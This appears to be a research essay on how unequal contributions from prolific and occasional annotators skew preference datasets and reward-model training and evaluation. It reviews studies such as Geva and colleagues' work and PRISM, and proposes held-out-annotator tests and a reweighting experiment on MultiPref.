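BERT could often recognise prolific writers from their text alone. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a person's examples or wrongly attributes other people's to them. BERT scored 0.8 for the writer of 24% of OpenBookQA, between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, and below 0.5 in MNLI.

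For the last row of the table, Geva and colleagues chose five sets of five low-volume annotators in each dataset. They removed each set's examples from training, tested the model on them, and compared the result with a random split of the same size, where the same people could appear in both training and testing. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five sets. The largest drop, 23 points, is based on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but large drops in all five sets are unlikely to be chance.

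Holding out the annotator who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA barely changed accuracy, which fell by 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.7. The model could therefore handle questions from a prolific annotator it hadn't trained on, but it did badly when the unseen annotators had written only a few questions.

Occasional writers may have written harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this explanation on the five most prolific writers in each dataset by moving 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into training while keeping the training set the same size. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model needed to see the writer's style, but in MNLI accuracy barely changed. They didn't repeat this test for the occasional writers, so difficulty may still explain part of the 23-point drop.

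Preference annotators mostly choose between answers that AI systems wrote, so the data contains less of their own phrasing and the effect may be weaker. It could still occur in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where people write their own prompts, because a reward model could learn to associate one prolific person's prompt style with long answers. OpenAssistant is closer to the 2019 datasets because volunteers wrote most of the replies that other volunteers ranked. A prolific annotator's preferences also influence the reward model through the choices themselves, whether or not the model can recognise who made them.

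No published study of preference data appears to have repeated the test with prolific and occasional annotators held out separately.

### Two averages that nearly agree

Ghafouri and colleagues report a comparison that seems to point the other way. They looked for PRISM participants who had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. They kept the 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, and sorted them by likely cause. They then averaged the size of the differences in two ways, first counting every case equally and then counting every annotator equally within each category:

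| Likely cause | Cases | Average over cases | Average over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 35.0 | 33.2 |

The averages differ by less than one point in every category and by 1.8 points overall. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that prolific annotators did not distort their categories, and reported only the average over cases in their main results.

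That conclusion suits their purpose, but we can infer little about taste from it because the averages measure how much people contradicted themselves, not which answers they liked. Two annotators who each changed a score by 30 points could want opposite things from an assistant. The last category also contains only one case, so its two averages had to match.

Unequal volumes could make little difference here. The two averages can differ only if some people supplied several cases, and the paper doesn't report how many each annotator supplied. PRISM asked everybody for six conversations, so its volumes are far less unequal than the 40-to-1 ratio in the invented dataset. Suppose half the people in a dataset make twice as many comparisons as the other half, and the busier half chooses detail 80% of the time and the other half 40%. The average over comparisons is 67% and the average over people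 is 60%, a gap of 7 points. The same preferences produce a gap of 28 points in the invented dataset, where volumes are much more unequal. Close agreement in PRISM is therefore no evidence that the averages would agree in OpenAssistant.

In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the more consistent half of annotators with the less consistent half in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results don't concern how much each person annotated, but they show that consistency, which looks like pure quality, can go along with a particular opinion. If prolific annotators are more consistent, they might also be stricter about harm.

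### Testing for a difference in taste

A developer who has annotator identifiers can test the premise before training anything:

1. For each annotator, calculate how often they chose the longer answer.
2. Average these rates over comparisons and over people, and record the gap.
3. Shuffle the volumes among the annotators at random, so that each person keeps their rate but gets somebody else's volume, and calculate the gap again.
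4. Repeat the shuffle a few thousand times to see how large a gap arises by chance.

In the invented dataset, the real gap is 28 points and a typical shuffled gap is about 4 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The developer could repeat the test for other properties, such as bullet points, refusals or a friendly tone. With twenty properties, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the developer should check any finding on a second batch of data.

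A gap can also arise because prolific annotators judged different prompts. The cleanest comparison uses answer pairs that both a prolific and an occasional annotator judged. MultiPref has such pairs, but PRISM does not.

### Test sets share the skew

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the standard definition of this accuracy, the proportion of test comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. Each comparison counts equally, so prolific annotators have more weight in the test, just as they do in the training loss.

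If the developer sets aside a random tenth of the invented dataset for testing, 80% of the test comparisons will come from the ten prolific annotators. A model that always prefers detail and one that always prefers terseness would have these scores:

| | Model that prefers detail | Model that prefers terseness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over comparisons | 72% | 28% |
| Accuracy over people | 44% | 56% |
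| Accuracy for prolific annotators | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy for occasional annotators | 40% | 60% |

A developer who tried inverse-volume weights and checked them on this test set would see accuracy fall from 72% to 28%. The drop would occur because the weights worked as intended, but the developer would probably go back to counting every comparison equally.

Public reward-model benchmarks don't solve this because they typically assume one universal preference, as Zhou and Li (2026) observe in *RMGAP*. In their benchmark, each prompt has four answers in different styles, and the right choice depends on the user's preference. The best of 24 leading reward models reached 49.27% accuracy. The result doesn't concern prolific annotators, but it shows that a model can do well on the usual benchmarks and still choose poorly when users' preferences differ.

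### Held-out annotators

Geva and colleagues recommend that no annotator appear in both the training and test sets. For preference data, that means reserving all of some annotators' comparisons for testing. A random 90/10 split would put about 720 of a prolific annotator's 800 comparisons in training and 80 in the test set, so the model could score well by learning that person's habits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. Good results would show only that the model fitted those people's judgements.

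Holding people out doesn't settle how to average the results. The developer should report two figures. If a_i is the model's accuracy for held-out annotator i, who made n_i comparisons, and m is the number of held-out annotators, these are

accuracy over comparisons = Σ_i n_i a_i / Σ_i n_i,

accuracy over people = (1/m) Σ_i a_i.

A large difference between them shows that the model serves prolific and occasional annotators unequally well, but not necessarily that it has failed to learn anyone's preferences. In the invented dataset, occasional annotators choose terseness only 60% of the time, so no model with one fixed ranking can predict more than 60% of their choices, compared with 80% for prolific annotators. A useful comparison is a model trained only on other occasional annotators. If it predicts the held-out occasional annotators' choices much better than the pooled model does, the pooled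 model has probably missed something they want.

The developer also has to choose the held-out annotators carefully. Drawing 11 of the 110 at random would carry a one-in-three chance of getting no prolific annotators. It is safer to divide all 110 into five groups, each with 2 prolific and 20 occasional annotators, and train five models, leaving out a different group each time. Each annotator's data is then left out of one model's training.

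### What happens when researchers change the weights

No published study seems to compare the same reward model trained with equal weights, caps and inverse-volume weights, though a brief search could have missed one. The closest work changes the weights for other reasons.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learned a separate weight for every comparison. They started with 155,577 votes from users of Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and a smaller target set of comparisons about mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. Every weight began at 1. They trained a reward model for a while, calculated how a small change in each weight would have altered the loss on the target set, adjusted the weights and continued.

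The weighted model had a loss of 0.578 on new comparisons of the same technical kind, about 15% below that of the same model trained without weights. The unweighted loss must therefore have been about 0.68, close to the 0.693 that a model would get by giving every answer a 50% chance. This small model, with half a billion parameters, had learned very little about technical answers from the unweighted votes. Weights can therefore make a large difference to a real reward model. But these weights favoured comparisons that helped with a chosen subject, regardless of who made them, so the gain doesn't show how prolific and occasional users differ.

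Driss and colleagues also used a formula to set each comparison's weight from its features. A developer could use the annotator's volume as the only feature, and the method would learn how steeply weights should fall as volume rises. The result would depend on the target set, and if prolific annotators supplied most of it, the method would probably learn to favour them.

Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority verdicts and another on every annotator's individual judgement. On pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the first model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the second model. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Including dissenting judgements lowered the model's confidence, but the comparison doesn't separate dissenters by how many judgements they contributed.

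A simulation in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* shows that over-representation can change which answer ranks highest. A language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators with varied tastes. Descriptions about romance received the highest average reward at first, but adding near-copies of some descriptions put those about art in the lead. Weighting the descriptions to account for the copies returned the average rewards to roughly their original values. The simulation over-represented answers rather than annotators and used no human judgments, so it supports the general mechanism but not a particular size of effect.

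Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model. Whether weighting them by volume improves it is also an open question.

### A retraining experiment

MultiPref would be a practical place to run the missing experiment, because it records who made each judgement. According to *ResponseRank*, about 26% of its judgements are ties, which leaves roughly 30,000 usable comparisons. The experiment could go as follows:

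1. Publish each annotator's volume and the effective number of annotators. If volumes are nearly equal, the weightings will hardly differ and the experiment should move to another dataset.
2. Divide the annotators into five groups with a similar mix of volumes, and divide the pairs into five groups as well.
3. For each run, leave out one group of annotators and one group of pairs, and test only on the left-out people's judgements of the left-out pairs. Otherwise the model could already have seen other people's verdicts on a test pair.
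4. Train the same starting model with equal weights, a cap at the median volume, square-root weights and inverse-volume weights. Scale each set of weights to an average of 1 and use the same random seeds.
5. Train one more model with equal weights on a random subset whose size matches the effective number of comparisons under inverse-volume weighting.

Each run would train on about 19,000 comparisons and test on about 1,200, so five runs would give around 6,000 test comparisons and cover every annotator. Inverse-volume weighting changes whose taste the model learns and also loses information, and the extra model in step 5 helps to separate these two effects. If the inverse-volume model and the subset model were equally inaccurate for prolific annotators, lost information would be the more likely cause of the inaccuracy.

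The researchers should report accuracy averaged over comparisons, averaged over people, and separately for prolific and occasional annotators. Each weighting will probably do best on the average it is designed to optimize, so naming a single winner would not show which weighting is better. It would be more useful to report how much accuracy one group gains, how much the other loses, and whether the losses are on questions of fact or style. MultiPref's annotators rated truthfulness separately, which would help distinguish the two.

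A change in accuracy may still have little effect on the finished assistant. One way to check is to have each reward model pick the best of 16 answers to several hundred new prompts. If models trained with different annotator weights nearly always picked the same answer, the choice of weighting would hardly matter in practice. Where they picked different answers, people who had never annotated for the project could choose the better one. Training with several random seeds would show how often two models disagree even when the annotator weights are the same.

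MultiPref relied on recruited crowdworkers and experts, so we couldn't extend a finding of no difference there to volunteers who chose how long to stay. OpenAssistant would be a better test for volunteers, but its public dataset gives only one merged rank for each reply. OpenAssistant's organisers would have to run the experiment themselves or release the individual rankings with anonymous annotator identifiers.
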